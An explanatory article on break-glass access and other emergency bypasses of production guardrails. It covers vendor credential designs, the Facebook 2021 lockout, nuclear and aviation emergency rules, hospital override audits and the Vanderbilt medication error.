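# Break-glass access and the bypassing of guardrails during incident response

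## Emergency bypasses and why production systems have them

Organisations that run large computer systems use controls to block, delay or check dangerous operations. Many also keep emergency ways to bypass those controls when something has broken and the normal way to fix it is blocked or too slow. The best known is break-glass access, named after the fire alarm behind a pane of glass.

In a hypothetical outage, an online shop's checkout stops accepting payments at two in the morning, and an automatic alert wakes the engineer on call. Within ten minutes she finds that an edit made that evening left the wrong address for the payment database in a configuration file. The fix is one line, but her account can only read the file, a second engineer must approve any edit, and the release system will then take most of an hour to send the corrected file to several thousand machines. The shop loses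 sales the whole time. The same delay in ambulance dispatch software would endanger people.

*Production* means the live systems and data that users depend on, as opposed to the copies engineers use for building and testing. An *incident* is an event that degrades or threatens a production service and calls for a prompt response. Engineers reach production with *credentials*, the passwords, keys or tokens that prove who they are. Those credentials carry *privileges*, the operations the system will let them perform. *Approval* means someone else must agree before an operation goes ahead. A *gradual rollout* releases a change to a small part of the system first, perhaps one machine in a hundred, and extends it only while health checks pass. Privilege limits, approvals and gradual rollouts are all *guardrails*, controls that block, delay or check a dangerous operation.

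The case for guardrails rests at least as much on human error as on distrust. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, assumes that well-meaning people will mistype commands and fall for fraudulent emails. It recommends least privilege, which means giving each person, program and machine only the permissions that its task needs. An engineer whose tool can only restart a named service can do limited harm, while one with full administrator powers in an interactive session can accidentally delete almost anything. Google is working towards removing direct human access to production, so that engineers act through automation that makes predictable, controlled changes.

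Narrow tools handle the failures their designers foresaw. When these tools cannot recover the system, Barrett and colleagues see two options: build a break-glass mechanism that opens a session with broader powers, or give somebody the underlying credentials in a way that cannot be reasonably audited. An organisation that doesn't build a break-glass mechanism may therefore end up with a worse form of emergency access, one it cannot reasonably audit.

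### Four kinds of bypass, and two borders

An *emergency bypass* is any sanctioned way to suspend a guardrail in an emergency. The four kinds differ in which guardrail they suspend.

- *Break-glass access* lifts the limits on who may do what. It consists of emergency credentials or permissions that let a person past normal access controls, at the price of an alarm and a later review. The shop's engineer would use it to gain the right to edit the file.
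- An *emergency change* is a change to production that skips some of the usual testing, approval or staging because somebody has declared it urgent. The engineer may already hold every privilege she needs. What she skips is the queue.
- A *kill switch* is a prepared control that turns a feature or code path off quickly, often everywhere at once, and so does without gradual rollout. Google calls its version a red button. Had the fault come from a new discount feature, the engineer could have removed the feature from every machine in one step.
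- An *override* is a user's instruction to a system to proceed despite a warning or block, such as an extra word typed after a command to force a deletion that the tool has just refused. It often needs no special credentials at all.

A single repair can involve more than one kind of bypass. The shop's engineer might use break-glass access to edit the file and then push the edit out as an emergency change.

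Break-glass access also varies in strength. Barrett and colleagues describe a mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely. Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager is more limited. Administrators can let chosen emergency responders take up critical privileges without waiting for approval, but the privileges are temporary, and the tool logs who held them and when. Administrators can also require a written justification.

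The same tool handles routine temporary elevation of privileges, as when a database administrator gets extra permissions for an afternoon of planned maintenance after a colleague approves the request. Both uses involve expiry times, logs and justifications. They differ in whether the guardrail operated or somebody suspended it. If an engineer requests elevated privileges during an outage and a colleague approves them within twenty seconds without reading the request, the approval still took place. Under the definitions used here, this is therefore routine elevation, and it sets off no break-glass alarm even though the check was about as weak as having none.

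An unsanctioned workaround gets past a guardrail by a route that the organisation never agreed to, such as a borrowed password. Suppose an engineer finds the emergency account broken and, with her manager's consent over the telephone, uses an administrator's key that has been on her laptop since an old project. This is still a workaround, though perhaps a forgivable one. Nobody set up that key for emergency access, its use raises no alarm, and a review will follow only if she or the manager asks for one. Sanctioned bypasses exist partly to make such improvisation unnecessary. Barrett and colleagues argue that engineers without a proper place to test will test in production and circumvent the controls, and engineers dealing with an outage are probably no more patient.

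### The trade as an inequality

Using a bypass buys time and adds risk. In its simplest form, the bypass pays when

L × t > p × D

where L is the loss per minute while the service is down, t is the number of minutes that the bypass saves, p is the probability of a harmful error that the bypass adds, and D is the damage such an error would do.

Suppose an outage costs $10,000 a minute and a bypass shortens it by 15 minutes, saving $150,000, but also raises the chance of a harmful error by one percentage point.

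| Invented case | Gain from speed | Expected added damage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error would do $5 million of damage | $150,000 | $50,000 | Use the bypass |
| An error would do $50 million of damage | $150,000 | $500,000 | Keep to the guardrail |

The bypass breaks even when a mistake could destroy $15 million. The outage, the engineer and the time saved are the same in both rows, so the result depends on how much a mistake could destroy. In the $50 million case, the bypass would be worthwhile only if it saved more than 50 minutes or added less than 0.3 per cent to the risk.

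The minutes saved are measured against the fastest *permitted* repair. If the engineer could restore yesterday's file in five minutes with her existing privileges, a bypass that takes four minutes saves one, however long a full release would take. Likewise, the probability covers only the risk added beyond that of the permitted repair, since approved changes also go wrong.

The inequality also relies on the average loss, which a company should not do when a rare loss could destroy it, and it fits poorly where no one can reverse the damage. It covers only a single use of the bypass and omits the ongoing risk of keeping one, since an attacker may find it even when there is no incident.

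An incident makes speed more valuable and errors more likely. Barrett and colleagues ask readers how many of the commands improvised during an outage are one slip away from making it worse, and they warn that broad break-glass access often bypasses some or all of the safety checks that would catch the slip. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shop's losses double to $20,000 a minute, while haste and the broader access push the added risk from 1 to 8 per cent. The gain from saving 15 minutes rises to $300,000, but the expected damage in the $5 million case rises from $50,000 to $400,000, so a bypass that was worth using at the start of the night is now expected to cost more than it saves.

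The engineer is in a poor position to notice this. She can read the loss per minute off a screen, but she has to guess the probability and the damage, which means guessing how reliable she is. Organisations therefore have a reason to decide beforehand who may use a bypass and when.

### The same device in reactors, aircraft and hospitals

US nuclear regulators faced the same trade-off, and their experience shows what can happen without a bypass. An American reactor runs under a licence whose technical specifications set operating limits and prescribe detailed procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes to Permit Utilities to Take Certain Emergency Actions* (1982) explained that the regulations then allowed no departures from these terms, even in an emergency, and that plant operators were reluctant to break them even then. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in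 Pennsylvania, in which a reactor core partly melted, operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that inject water into the core under nitrogen pressure, before the nitrogen entered the core too. Nobody had foreseen this need during licensing, and the technical specifications prohibited the action. The Commission also noted that a routine equipment test could come due during an emergency and take up the crew's attention or equipment they needed.

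The commissioners approved the proposal for publication by five votes to none, as their secretary, Chilk (1982), recorded in *Staff Requirements*. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), followed in April 1983. Paragraph (x) allows a licensee to take reasonable action that departs from its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. Under 10 CFR 50.72, the plant must notify the Commission as soon as practical, and always within one hour.

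The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a review group's recommendation, made after Three Mile Island, that the most senior regulatory staff available should concur in any departure from a plant's licence. It argued that waiting for its staff would defeat a rule meant for cases with no time to wait, and would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, perhaps to someone on site who was unqualified to judge. It chose to review each departure afterwards and to punish it only if the action was unreasonable in the circumstances. The exception would not apply where there was time for an ordinary licence amendment. The Commission conceded that its draft gave little guidance on how to recognise a qualifying emergency, and asked the public for help with that.

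Not everyone agreed on who should have the authority to depart from a technical specification. Commissioner Gilinsky wanted senior operators to hold it because, as he understood it, ordinary operators had no training in the basis and importance of the specifications. Yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft clarification, treated the senior operator as only the lowest rank that may decide. If more senior plant staff are available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither an operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement. The draft therefore gave priority to seniority over the knowledge of the limits that concerned Gilinsky. Any organisation that names an approver for its break-glass account has to make the same choice between seniority and knowledge.

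The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, part of a newer set of rules for commercial nuclear plants, repeats the wording of paragraph (x) almost exactly.

Pilots have a looser version. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any of the general operating rules in that part of the code "to the extent required to meet that emergency". No second person has to approve. The pilot must file a written report only if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. However, a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must notify the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance, according to the FAA's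 *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

The health privacy rules contain the least detailed of these provisions, but also the closest to break-glass access in computing because it covers access to electronic records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical safeguards*, 45 CFR 164.312, organisations that hold electronic health information must have procedures for obtaining necessary information "during an emergency". The provision does not specify who may declare an emergency or require anyone to report one. Accountability comes from two neighbouring requirements, that every user have a unique identifier and that the system record and examine activity. States can add requirements. For health information exchanges, which pass patient records between providers, the Code of Maryland Regulations' *Md. Code Regs. 10.25.18.11* requires the requesting provider to state a professional opinion that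 an emergency exists and attest that the conditions for access are met. The patient's condition must also make it impossible to ask for consent.

The nuclear and aviation rules share three elements: a real emergency, a named authority and a later account. The federal health rule specifies the emergency and leaves the rest to local procedure and the audit log. The later account varies most, from a telephone call within the hour to a letter that the regulator may never request. All three rules also limit the bypass to what is necessary, which corresponds to the minutes saved in the inequality. A reactor crew, for example, has no emergency authority if an equally good permitted action is immediately apparent.

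## How emergency credentials are designed and kept working

The shop's engineer could be blocked in two ways. The access system may be working but deny her access because her account can only read the configuration file. Or the system itself may have broken, so that nobody can sign in. This second case, called a *lockout*, requires a different design.

For most incidents, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends temporarily elevating staff privileges through the normal access system while that system still works. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* reserves break-glass access for when an outage, a mistake or an attack prevents staff from signing in the usual way. The emergency route has to work without the failed components, so organizations must build it beforehand and keep it separate.

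Google (2024) makes the same distinction for its own production systems. Staff who need more than the everyday tools request temporary membership of a privileged role, usually for less than a day. Another authorised person must approve each request, even in an emergency, and requests for sufficiently sensitive services must cite a production emergency in progress. The one exception is a lockout, when one person may open a command session on a machine alone, using keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware. The approved grants are therefore routine elevation, and only the offline keys are break-glass access in the full sense.

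### The Facebook lockout of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook (now Meta) lost contact with its own data centres. According to the company's account, published the next day (Facebook, 2021), someone issued a command during routine maintenance to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the data centres. The command took down every connection in the backbone. An audit program should have stopped the command but had a bug.

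A second failure followed within moments. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, stop advertising themselves to the internet when they cannot reach the data centres, because that normally indicates a faulty connection. When the backbone went down, they all stopped advertising themselves, so nobody outside could find them even though they were still running.

Facebook's engineers normally connected remotely through the network that had failed. Their out-of-band network, a separate one meant to stay available in such a failure, was down too, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook had to send people to its data centres, which were hard to enter and held machines designed to be difficult to modify even with physical access. Activating the secure access procedures took more time. ThousandEyes, a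 network monitoring company, reported that the worldwide outage lasted more than seven hours.

Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, though it had never rehearsed losing the backbone. The engineers brought the load back without another systemwide failure.

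Facebook concluded that strong daily security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may be right, but outsiders cannot check it because the company did not say how many of the seven hours were due to the locked doors and hardened machines. It also did not explain why the out-of-band network failed along with the main one. A working out-of-band network would probably have shortened the outage without making the buildings easier to enter. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add.

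### One use from request to clean-up

Now suppose the shop has lost its identity provider, the service that verifies employees' identities for every other system, an arrangement called single sign-on. The checkout runs on a cluster, a group of machines managed together. The cluster also relies on the identity provider, so the engineer cannot reach it to repair the configuration. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes how to get access in this situation. The vendors publish almost no timings, so the minutes below are rough estimates for the shop.

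The engineer signs in to a separate account that does not use the identity provider, enters a code from a second device, and asks for an emergency *role*, a set of privileges prepared months earlier and left dormant. The system refuses anyone who last proved their identity more than an hour ago, which stops a thief from using a session the engineer left open on a laptop. The request takes about two minutes if the second device is within reach.

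By convention, the engineer gives her reason for using the emergency role by putting the incident number in the session name. She must also attach her own username, and the system rejects anyone else's. Without these two details, a reviewer would see only that somebody had used the role. Typing them takes seconds, but the username requirement means the role works only from the command line, not the web console. Barrett and colleagues recommend references such as ticket numbers over free text because a program can check that the ticket exists and concerns the system in question.

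**Grant.** The role becomes active as soon as she meets these conditions. Because it already exists, she does not have to create it with tools that may also be failing. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* adds approval by a colleague or manager as appropriate, with stand-ins if the usual approver does not answer. An approver can catch misuse or a bad diagnosis. At night, approval might take one to ten minutes, and at $10,000 a minute a ten-minute wait costs the shop $100,000. AWS also suggests handling the request in the company's existing service-request system. If staff sign in to that system through the failed identity provider, the engineer cannot submit the request. The same guidance warns against this kind of shared dependency.

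Every use of the emergency role notifies the on-call staff, which exposes an intruder without delaying a legitimate user. The notification has to reach somebody within minutes, so AWS advises against sending it to a ticket queue. Notifications also have to cover every region where operators work, because a rule created in one region misses events recorded in another.

The emergency role gives access only to clusters on a list, which limits the damage from stolen credentials or a mistyped command. Within each cluster it normally gives full administrative powers, because the fault could be anywhere. The restriction doesn't slow the response if the list is correct, but if someone forgot to add a cluster, such as the one that runs checkout, the engineer might lose an hour.

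**Expiry.** She can set the session to last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, up to the shop's limit. Expiry closes sessions that people forget. If hers expires during the repair, she has to repeat the request, which takes another two minutes.

One log records who took on the emergency role, and another records what that person did in the cluster. Logging takes none of the engineer's time and gives the later review something to examine. The quality of the record depends on the tool. Barrett and colleagues warn that a log may show only that somebody opened a powerful interactive session, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade command recording.

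**Rotation of the secret.** The temporary credentials in this example expire, so nobody needs to replace them. If the engineer had taken a fixed password from a safe, she could use it again next month, so the shop should change it once the incident is over. This might take 20 minutes, but it wouldn't delay getting the checkout working again. Google advises its cloud customers not to automate these password changes. A program that can change a top-level administrator's password needs top-level privileges itself, which makes it another attractive target for attackers.

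The whole procedure might therefore take three minutes without an approver and perhaps 13 with a slow one. If the emergency repair itself is 15 minutes faster than the permitted one, a 13-minute procedure reduces the time saved to two minutes.

AWS describes a payments technology company that tested this design across more than 50 AWS accounts before a large migration, and it credits the testing with preventing lockouts. The testing was sensible, but an emergency route can only shorten a lockout, not prevent one. Since no lockout happened, the migration does not show that the route works under real conditions. AWS also says that teams most often overlook the network connection. Emergency credentials restore a person's identity and privileges, but they are useless if that person cannot reach the machine, so they would not have helped Facebook's engineers while their networks were down.

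### How many accounts, whose, and where the keys go

Google, Microsoft and AWS tell customers to create emergency accounts that do not depend on the normal sign-on system, though their advice differs on several details. Microsoft's advice is for Entra, its service for managing staff identities.

| Choice | Google | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Two to five | At least two | As few as possible, or one shared top-level user |
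| Owner | No individual employee | Usually nobody; individual accounts are an alternative | One administrator per account, unless the top-level user is shared |
| Proof of identity | Password and hardware security key | Passkey or certificate | Password and a second factor |
| Storage | Physical, in several offices | Fireproof safes in separate places | Credential vault for the shared user's password |

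A single account is not enough, because a broken key, a lost password or a suspension would make it useless. Each additional account adds a powerful credential that someone could steal, which is why Google stops at five.

A shared emergency account remains usable when any employee leaves, but its log does not show who was using it. AWS's solution is to check the vault's records to see who retrieved the password. Microsoft prefers shared accounts but accepts individual ones, which make people more accountable and let them work remotely.

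Emergency accounts also need exemptions from some of the rules that protect ordinary accounts. Companies often block sign-ins from unfamiliar devices or places, and one badly written rule can block everybody. Microsoft tells customers to exempt all their emergency accounts from such rules, while Google asks for at least one exempt account. Microsoft also wants emergency accounts to hold their privileges permanently, because requiring approval can lock out every administrator. In its example, every administrator has to request administrative powers and get approval, but nobody has named an approver. Entra then treats the currently active administrators as the approvers, but none is active, so nobody can approve a request.

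With so many exemptions, the remaining protection has to be strong. A hardware security key is a small device that proves its holder's identity and resists fraudulent sign-in pages. Google recommends at least two for each account. Microsoft recommends that emergency accounts use a different sign-in method from administrators' everyday accounts, so that a single failure doesn't disable both. Microsoft's advice on multifactor authentication is inconsistent. *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a workshop guide, tells customers to exempt at least one account from it in case the service fails. The Entra guidance treats multifactor authentication as mandatory and addresses the same risk by recommending a method with few outside dependencies. The Entra advice seems better, since a stolen password alone would open the exempt account.

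Google advises against storing emergency passwords in software password managers, while AWS recommends a secure credential vault for the shared user's password. A vault controls and records who takes the password out. But if people sign in to the vault through the identity provider, they can't open it when that provider is down and they need the password. A safe doesn't depend on the identity provider, although somebody has to travel to it. Google suggests keeping the password apart from the security keys, and the workshop guide requires more than one person to open the credential store. This *split custody* prevents a dishonest employee from acting alone, but it can delay the repair if someone can't be reached.

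Barrett and colleagues also restrict who can use break-glass access and where. They would generally give it only to site reliability engineers, the staff responsible for keeping a service running. If the failed system normally checks each person and device regardless of location, they would allow the bypass only from "panic rooms", particular places with extra physical security. Microsoft requires a designated secure workstation. An engineer at home might spend longer travelling to a panic room than repairing the fault, so the restriction suits credentials that could damage the whole company better than those for one service.

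AWS also recommends a separate procedure for each kind of failure, such as an unavailable identity provider or an expired certificate, because people tend to overuse a general one. One emergency arrangement that AWS offers for failures of its own sign-on product still needs the customer's outside identity provider. It is less work to maintain than a fully independent arrangement but covers fewer failures. AWS's *Break glass access* includes the loss of a company's entire identity or cloud team among the cases to prepare for.

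Emergency credentials can also stop working without anyone noticing. A clean-up program may delete an unused account, a reorganisation may remove the role it relied on, or the last person who knew the safe's combination may leave. Microsoft asks for a test at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes, covering the sign-in, an administrative task, the alarm and the list of authorised people. AWS adds tests in which an operator tries to take on the emergency role without the second-factor code, then with a sign-in that is too old, and the system must refuse both attempts. Testing only successful entry could have missed a fault in earlier versions of the AWS design, where turning off the second-factor setting made the system reject users who had supplied a code, when an administrator would expect the code to become optional.

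### Exceptions written into the access rules

Computer scientists have tried to make exceptions part of the access rules, so that nobody needs a special account. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, start from a policy *p* that answers each request with "allow" or "deny". They write

p ⊑ p′

when every sequence of actions that *p* allows is also allowed under *p′*, which makes *p* at least as strict. If p_reg is the regular policy, the emergency levels are all the policies that are more permissive:

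L = { p : p_reg ⊑ p and p ≠ p_reg }

An authorised person activates one or more levels when an emergency begins. For each request, the system checks the regular policy and then the active levels, starting with those closest to the regular policy. It stops at the first "allow" and refuses the request if every active policy gives "deny".

In their example, the regular policy lets only the patient who owns a medical record read, change or delete it. A low emergency level lets any user read any record. When a doctor asks for an unconscious patient's medication list, the regular policy denies the request and the emergency level allows it, though the doctor still cannot delete anything. The level also carries *obligations*, duties that the system must fulfil as a condition of access. Here it must log the access in detail and ask the doctor to confirm the override.

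With this construction, activating a level never takes away a right that somebody already had, and the system uses an exception close to the regular policy when one is enough. However, the system must refuse access if it cannot fulfil one of the obligations, so a broken logging service could keep the doctor from the medication list. A designer has to decide whether unlogged emergency access is worse than no access.

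Later models changed other parts of the access decision. *How to securely break into RBAC* (Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues, 2009) added "break the glass" as a third possible answer beside "grant" and "deny", and described its introduction at a Portuguese healthcare institution where the law restricted access to genetic information. *Rumpole* (Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman, 2014) can treat "no emergency" and "not known" differently, whereas earlier languages for break-glass rules assumed there was no emergency unless evidence showed one. The distinction matters when an outage has also disabled the monitoring. Tasali et al. (2020) placed an override policy on top of existing medical access policies and formally verified that a sample combination met the original goals while allowing wider access in an emergency.

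Brucker and Petritsch argue that their approach avoids the extra work and the risk of theft that come with emergency accounts. This is true as long as the software that evaluates the policies is running. In a lockout it may not be, and then even a perfectly specified exception cannot be used. The formal models allow for repairs that a working system would otherwise forbid, but they do not replace emergency credentials kept in a safe.

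### Cloudflare opens its emergency routes to more people

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, uses its own security products to control access to its infrastructure. A failure across its network can therefore cut staff off from the tools they need to repair it. Cloudflare said in 2026 that only "a handful of people" could previously use its break-glass routes, which gave them a limited set of tools.

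After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare listed the tools that engineers need to see what is happening, find faults and change production. It then built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies. Small teams tried them first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people took part in an engineering-wide drill. Cloudflare says that automation keeps these emergency routes working and that drills teach people to use them under pressure. It has not published how long participants took to get in, how many failed, or how many people may now use the routes, so the drill shows effort but is weak evidence of how well the routes work.

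Widening access in this way goes against Barrett and colleagues' advice to keep it highly restricted. Each additional holder is another person who might be deceived by an attacker or make a mistake with unfamiliar tools. We can use invented numbers to illustrate how quickly the risks and benefits grow. Suppose each holder has a 30 per cent chance of being reachable within ten minutes at night and a 0.5 per cent chance each year of having the credential stolen, and that these chances are independent.

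| Holders | Chance that at least one is reachable | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Increasing the number of holders from five to 20 greatly improves availability, but increasing it from 20 to 200 adds almost nothing and multiplies the risk of theft more than sixfold. The independence assumption overstates even the first gain, since an outage like Facebook's can cut off every holder at once. The objection to wide access is strong for a credential that can change everything.

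This argument is weaker for Cloudflare's 18 services, because the person reached must also understand the broken service. Five specialists per service would come to 90 people. If each could access only one service, a stolen credential or a mistake would normally affect only that service. Cloudflare has not said whether its emergency access is restricted this way.

Emergency tools can also limit mistakes. Barrett and colleagues describe a proxy, an intermediate machine through which an administrator sends commands during an emergency. It can connect only to the relevant machines and can require a colleague to approve each command. Reviewing each command slows the repair, but it lets the colleague judge exactly what will run, whereas approving a whole session would allow anything the administrator typed afterward.

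## Review after use, and overrides that become routine

A *post-use review* examines each use of an emergency bypass after the event. The engineer gets access during the outage without waiting for a colleague's check, and explains her actions to a colleague later, when a delay does almost no harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the same trade-off when it declined to require its own staff's approval before a reactor crew could take an emergency action.

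The exchange works only if people use the bypass rarely and the log records every use under the right name. Someone who understands the work must also read the log soon afterwards, and the organisation must act on what that person finds. Otherwise it has given up the earlier check and got little in return. Much of the best evidence comes from hospitals, which let thousands of staff override access limits and have sometimes counted how often staff do so.

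### Reviewing a single use

Suppose the shop's engineer used break-glass access on Tuesday night to correct the address of the payment database. A reviewer needs the username and incident number she gave when she requested access, its start and end times, the privileges she held and every change she made. Barrett and colleagues favour log entries that identify an exact action, such as sending out a configuration file with a particular cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of its contents). Such an entry lets the reviewer compare the old file with the new one.

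On Wednesday morning, a teammate who took no part in the repair confirms that she was the one who used the access and that it has ended. This check takes a few minutes and should not wait, because an intruder might still be inside. The team can discuss the event more fully at its weekly meeting, where a Google reliability team might review the break-glass events of the previous on-call shift.

The reviewer should be someone other than the user, but should know the work. Barrett and colleagues usually prefer a teammate or manager, who can tell what an action does and whether a colleague repeatedly accesses data she doesn't need. They acknowledge that such a reviewer may be too close to the person under review. At Google, a central team looks for outside attackers, because an attacker who moves between teams may leave only a couple of unusual events in each.

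At the meeting, the reviewer asks whether there was a real incident, whether a permitted repair would have been about as fast, and whether every change served the repair. He also checks for changes that should have been undone, such as a permission that the engineer loosened and forgot to restore. Then he asks why she needed the bypass. She needed it because on-call engineers have no permitted way to correct a file that can stop the checkout.

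That answer should lead the team to repair the normal path. The team assigns someone to build, by a fixed date, a command that restores the last working version of that one file, and it gives on-call engineers permission to run the command. The next engineer who encounters the same fault will not need break-glass access. The review stays open until the command works.

### How the time for each review runs out

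Suppose the shop can spare 20 hours a month for reviews, and a proper review takes ten minutes.

| Uses a month (invented) | Time available for each | Hours needed at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 hours | 0.7 |
| 40 | 30 minutes | 6.7 |
| 400 | 3 minutes | 67 |
| 4,000 | 18 seconds | 667 |

At 4,000 uses, the reviewers could examine a random sample of 120, or 3 per cent. This would miss most single acts of misuse but could find habitual misuse. Someone who misused the bypass once would have a 3 per cent chance of having that use reviewed, while someone who misused it 20 times would have about a 46 per cent chance of having at least one of those uses reviewed.

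Norwegian hospitals have gone well beyond the situation in the last row of the table. Their record systems commonly have two exceptions to the normal access rules. The general one, called actualisation, lets staff open a record that the rules would otherwise block, usually after choosing a reason from a list. The other is meant for real emergencies.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed access logs from a hospital record system and concluded that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. In March 2006, hospitals in the Central Norway health region logged more than 295,000 of these exceptions, called actualisations. About 43 per cent of the 12,258 users made at least one, and together they opened about 54 per cent of 99,352 patients' records this way. Reviewing each actualisation for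 ten minutes would have taken more than 49,000 hours and occupied roughly 330 people full time. Rostad and Edsberg considered it infeasible to audit the log for misuse because it was so large and so many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative.

In a master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Magnussen and Stavik simulated two access systems, one that grants access by job and department and one that grants it to people taking part in a patient's treatment. They found that a complete audit was unfeasible at a large hospital under the job-based system, and expected the treatment-based system to be an improvement.

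Sørlandet Hospital, in southern Norway, switched to treatment-based access in October 2012. In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access control for patient records, Hystad (2014) counted 33,577 exceptions there in August and September 2013. That is nearly 17,000 a month, far too many to read, since reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 2,800 hours. Without a count from before the switch, it is unclear whether the new system reduced the number.

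However, only 180 of the 33,577 were emergency access. That is about 90 a month, which a reviewer could examine in 15 hours. The older figures from Central Norway are similar. Hystad gives 67 uses of the emergency exception in a month, though compared with the region's totals, the number looks more like a count of patients. A hospital that logs emergency access separately can therefore still review it properly. If it keeps both kinds in one log, the emergencies will be hard to find among the routine requests.

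### Reading the log and acting on it

A complete log can still record the wrong person. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, examined four hospital trusts and found that staff in two of them had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords. It also found that the trusts did not systematically control or follow up staff access to patient records, so the competent review that break-glass access depends on was largely missing.

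The reasons people give may be no more reliable. Hystad cites an earlier project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where a third of the most frequent users of actualisation made no conscious choice from the list of reasons. Software can narrow the search for misuse. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, a program scored about 7.3 million record views for unusual patterns and gave 150 an especially high score. Managers followed up 29. This made human review possible, but nobody knows how much misuse the program missed.

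Prompt follow-up seems to change behaviour. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial with 444 employees of a large American medical centre whose monitoring system had caught them opening patients' records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them that night to say that it had noticed and that such access violated privacy. It sent nothing to the other 225. Over the seven months of the trial, 4 people in the warned group (2 per cent) opened records without permission again, compared with 90 in the other group (40 per cent). The centre disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so the warning alone produced the difference.

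The trial gives qualified support to the claim that consequences matter. It took place at one centre, and one of its three authors works for Protenus, a company that sells compliance software to hospitals. The paper calls the trial non-randomised but reports that the warned employees were chosen at random. The trial also did not compare a fast warning with a slow one. Still, 27 per cent of the repeat violations in the unwarned group came within ten days of the first violation, usually too soon for a monthly review to have prevented them.

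Follow-up can also deter people from doing their jobs. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 5.1 per cent said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would record them. An engineer who expects a hostile review might likewise wait out an outage when she should use the bypass.

### The Vanderbilt medication error

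In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, was waiting for a scan and asked for something to calm her. A doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to get it from an electronic medication cabinet, which normally releases drugs that a doctor has ordered and a pharmacist has checked. An override gives access to many more drugs without that check.

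ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203*, a physician's web page that reproduces excerpts from the federal inspection report, gives the times. The order reached the system at 2:47 pm, and the pharmacy verified it at 2:49. Vaught couldn't find the drug under the patient's name. According to NPR's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry*, she had typed "VE", for Versed, without realising the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, typed "VE" again, and at 2:59 took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Court documents describe at least five warnings she missed or bypassed. She gave the injection and left, and Murphey died the next day.

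The sedative had already been available through the normal process for ten minutes. Vanderbilt's policy let staff skip the pharmacist's review if a delay would harm the patient. A radiology technician told the inspectors that if no nurse had come, the staff would have sent Murphey back to her ward, so a longer search would probably have postponed her scan at worst.

Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, that the hospital had told them to do so to avoid delays during an upgrade of its records system, and that Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 in three days. She had an obvious interest in saying this. But according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*, a former colleague called by the prosecution also testified that all the hospital's nurses faced delays at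 the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get past them. Vanderbilt had neither confirmed nor denied widespread use. The delays are therefore fairly well supported, but the figure of 20 rests on Vaught's word. The hospital could presumably have shown how common overrides were by publishing the cabinets' own counts.

By 2021, the hospital (VUMC) was tracking the volume of overrides. An internal document restricts them to urgent cases or direct supervision by a licensed practitioner, and gives the benchmark as "undefined, keep as low as possible". Without a number, staff have no agreed point at which to investigate a rise.

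### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. It describes how people in an organisation gradually come to treat departures from their own safety standards as normal, because each departure that causes no harm makes the next one seem safe. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and newcomers may learn the departure as the ordinary way to do the job.

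Overrides almost inevitably become routine when the danger is rare. Suppose one override in 10,000 leads to a dangerous error, and each nurse makes 1,000 overrides a year. A nurse has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through the year without such an error, and may reasonably feel that overrides are safe. But a hospital with 500 such nurses should expect about 50 errors a year. Only somebody who adds up the errors across the hospital can see the danger, which is a reason to review totals as well as individual uses.

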